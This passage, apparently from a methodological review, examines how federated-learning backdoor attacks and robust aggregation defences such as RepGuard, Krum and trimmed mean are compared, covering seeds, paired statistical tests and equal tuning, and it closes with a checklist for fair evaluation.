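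Results also depend on what the defence knows. Tusar and Sazid built a version of RepGuard that applies the attacker's exact trigger to the trusted examples and marks down clients whose models then give the target label. ASR fell from 0.49 to 0.12, with no loss of macro-F1. They suspect that similar knowledge explains many of the near-zero success rates in papers on such defences, though their experiment shows only that it could. A real server would not have the trigger, so results obtained with it belong in a separate column.

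Tusar and Sazid also tried an attacker who knew about RepGuard and trained their own model to look normal on clean data. This attacker did no better than the ordinary one (0.39 against 0.40). They acknowledge that some recent attacks are stronger, so a better-designed attack might still succeed.

### Seeds and paired tests

A seed can determine the model's starting parameters, the split of the data, which clients are malicious and the order of the training examples. Perifanis and Pavlidis's label-flipping results showed that these choices matter a lot in a small federation.

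Tusar and Sazid first used three seeds and found an average ASR of 0.36 for RepGuard at α = 0.1, but the average rose to 0.48 with six seeds. If the original three were among the six, the three new ones must have averaged 0.60. RepGuard's clear advantage over FLTrust on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 also disappeared with the extra seeds.

Such a shift is unsurprising given how much the runs varied. The standard deviation across the six seeds was 0.31, and a 95% confidence interval for an average over n seeds is

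mean ± t* · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation and t* depends on n. For six seeds, t* is 2.57 and the interval is 0.48 ± 0.33. For three seeds with the same spread, t* is 4.30 and the margin is ±0.77, which covers most of the range from 0 to 1. Narrowing the margin to ±0.1 would take about 40 seeds.

Comparing two rules can take far fewer seeds, because both rules can face the same conditions. The evaluator runs both with each seed, takes the difference for that seed, and tests whether the average difference is far enough from zero:

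t = average difference / (s_d / √n)

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose two rules have these success rates.

| Seed | Rule X | Rule Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Each rule's results span about 0.7, so the two groups overlap and an unpaired test gives p ≈ 0.5. But rule X beats the other rule by a similar margin every time. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.032, so a paired test gives t = 7.7 and p < 0.001.

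Pairing runs by seed works only if the same seed produces the same conditions in both runs. If one aggregation rule draws random numbers during training, every later draw from the same generator changes, and the two runs may end up with different malicious clients. Fixing the data split and the list of malicious clients before training avoids this.

At α = 0.1, Tusar and Sazid report p = 0.008 for RepGuard's lower ASR by a paired t-test, but p = 0.06 by the Wilcoxon test. With six pairs, the exact Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.06 when one rule has the lower ASR on five seeds and the other has it on the sixth, by the smallest margin of the six. The t-test uses the actual sizes of the differences, but it assumes they are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with six values, especially for a rate that cannot exceed 1. The evidence for RepGuard here is decent but not overwhelming.

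As with datasets, the Wilcoxon test needs at least six seeds to reach the usual 5% significance level, and more would be better.

RepGuard leads FLTrust on the first dataset in macro-F1 (p = 0.040) and in balanced accuracy, or mean per-class accuracy (p = 0.032). Correcting for just these two tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and neither lead would be statistically significant. The paper also reports many other tests. Running more seeds could show whether RepGuard is better on this dataset.

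### What standard settings changed

Dao and colleagues built their benchmark because papers on federated backdoors use such different settings that their results are hard to compare. Some attackers send one scaled-up update, some take part at fixed intervals, and others take part in every round of a long attack. Simulated client splits range from α = 0.2 to α = 0.9. In some papers all malicious clients share one dataset, which makes attacks such as Neurotoxin more effective because the malicious updates point the same way.

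Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. Most attacks added the trigger after normalising the image instead of before. The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, let poisoned inputs range from −2 to 2. Dao and colleagues say normalised inputs must lie between 0 and 1. This is not true under the usual normalisation, but the attack became much weaker once they corrected the code.

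The code for 3DFed, another attack, contained a faulty version of the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight worse at detecting malicious updates. Neurotoxin's evaluation reused its poisoned training data for testing. It also mapped one source class to one target class, while most other papers map every class to the target.

Dao and colleagues ran tests in which the attacker controlled 10% of the clients, each malicious client had its own data, and the server picked clients at random. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger among the malicious clients, did worse in these tests than an ordinary fixed trigger with the same number of pixels. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, its attack success rate (ASR) was 37.8%, against 58.2% for the fixed trigger. The original DBA paper had found the opposite, but its malicious clients all took part in the same rounds. With random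 selection, the pieces of the trigger arrive at different times. When Dao and colleagues used conditions similar to those in the original paper, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

The schedule changed the ranking of the defences even more. These are success rates for the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Repeated attack (%) | One-off scaled attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 99.4 |
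| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |

The trimmed mean is the worst of the five against the repeated attack, because each malicious update is only slightly unusual and trimming lets much of it through. It is nearly perfect against the one-off attack, where the scaled-up update is easy to trim. Krum does well against the repeated attack but badly against the one-off attack. Dao and colleagues note that several scaled updates lie close to one another, so Krum may pick one of them.

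Their summary that Krum "fails against single-shot attacks" is too broad, however. On handwritten characters, Krum held the same one-off attack to 0.6%.

### Equal tuning and equal information

Giving every defence the same settings can put some at a disadvantage. Dao and colleagues fixed the server's learning rate, which scales each step of the global model, at 0.1 for every defence that uses one. Their experiments with plain averaging showed that a low rate slows the backdoor's growth but makes it last longer, and they recommend 0.4 to 0.6. A defence that works best at 0.5 would look worse in their tables than it would at that rate.

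Default settings can also fail outright. In *SoK*, FoolsGold produced no results on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not suit the task, and some other defences needed a lower learning rate on non-IID data. Tusar and Sazid rebuilt P4P, a recent intrusion-detection defence, from its published description and got a macro-F1 of 0.074 on one dataset. They attributed the low score to missing details about its settings and declined to claim that their method was better. That seems right, because a bad result for a rival defence may only show that nobody tuned it.

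Abed and colleagues found that two rival frameworks, at their published settings, rejected nearly all honest updates on non-IID data, so they ran each framework at the most permissive setting at which it could still learn. This is fairer than using the published settings, although a search over several settings might have found a better one.

Unequal tuning can make one rule appear more accurate than another that is equally good. Suppose a setting's measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. If researchers try 20 equally good settings of their own rule and report the best result, that result will be about 1.9 points above the true accuracy on average. Trying a rival rule at only one setting doesn't inflate its score this way. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the inflation but keeps any real improvement from tuning, so each rule should get the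 same number of trials.

Evaluators also give different rules different information. Dao and colleagues rate Multi-Krum as the best detector of malicious clients, but they supplied it with the number of malicious updates in each round. Even with that information, and with the same type of trigger, 83% of its rejections were correct on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on handwritten characters.

### The minimum for a fair comparison

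Tusar and Sazid ask for a range of trigger strengths, an attack success rate measured without knowledge of the trigger, paired tests over several seeds and, for private training, a properly calculated privacy guarantee. Khan and colleagues add attacks tailored to each defence, realistic client data, and results per class and per client.

Hold fixed for every rule:

- the data, the client split, the malicious clients and the schedule of the attack, seed by seed
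- the model, the training algorithm and the way the server weights clients
- the number of settings tried, the validation data used to choose among them and the criterion for choosing, with plain averaging tuned as carefully as the rest
- the information available to the server, with separate results for rules that need clean data or the number of attackers

Vary:

- the attack, including at least one untargeted attack, one backdoor and one attack tailored to each rule
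- the strength of the attack, from a level that plain averaging survives to one that defeats most rules
- the share of malicious clients and the unevenness of the data
- the seed, at least six times

Report:

- clean accuracy with and without the attack, including for plain averaging
- ASR, robust accuracy and the background rate for backdoors
- the result for every seed, the average paired difference and its confidence interval
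- the worst attack for each rule as well as the average
- all the settings tried, the runs that failed and the code

Testing every combination of six aggregation rules, four attacks, three attack strengths, two levels of unevenness in the data and six seeds takes 864 runs per dataset, before any tuning. Another option that takes fewer runs is to test everything with one or two seeds, find the conditions in which each rule does worst, and then repeat those conditions for all the rules with six new seeds. The seeds have to be new because the search will have picked out some results that were bad only by chance.
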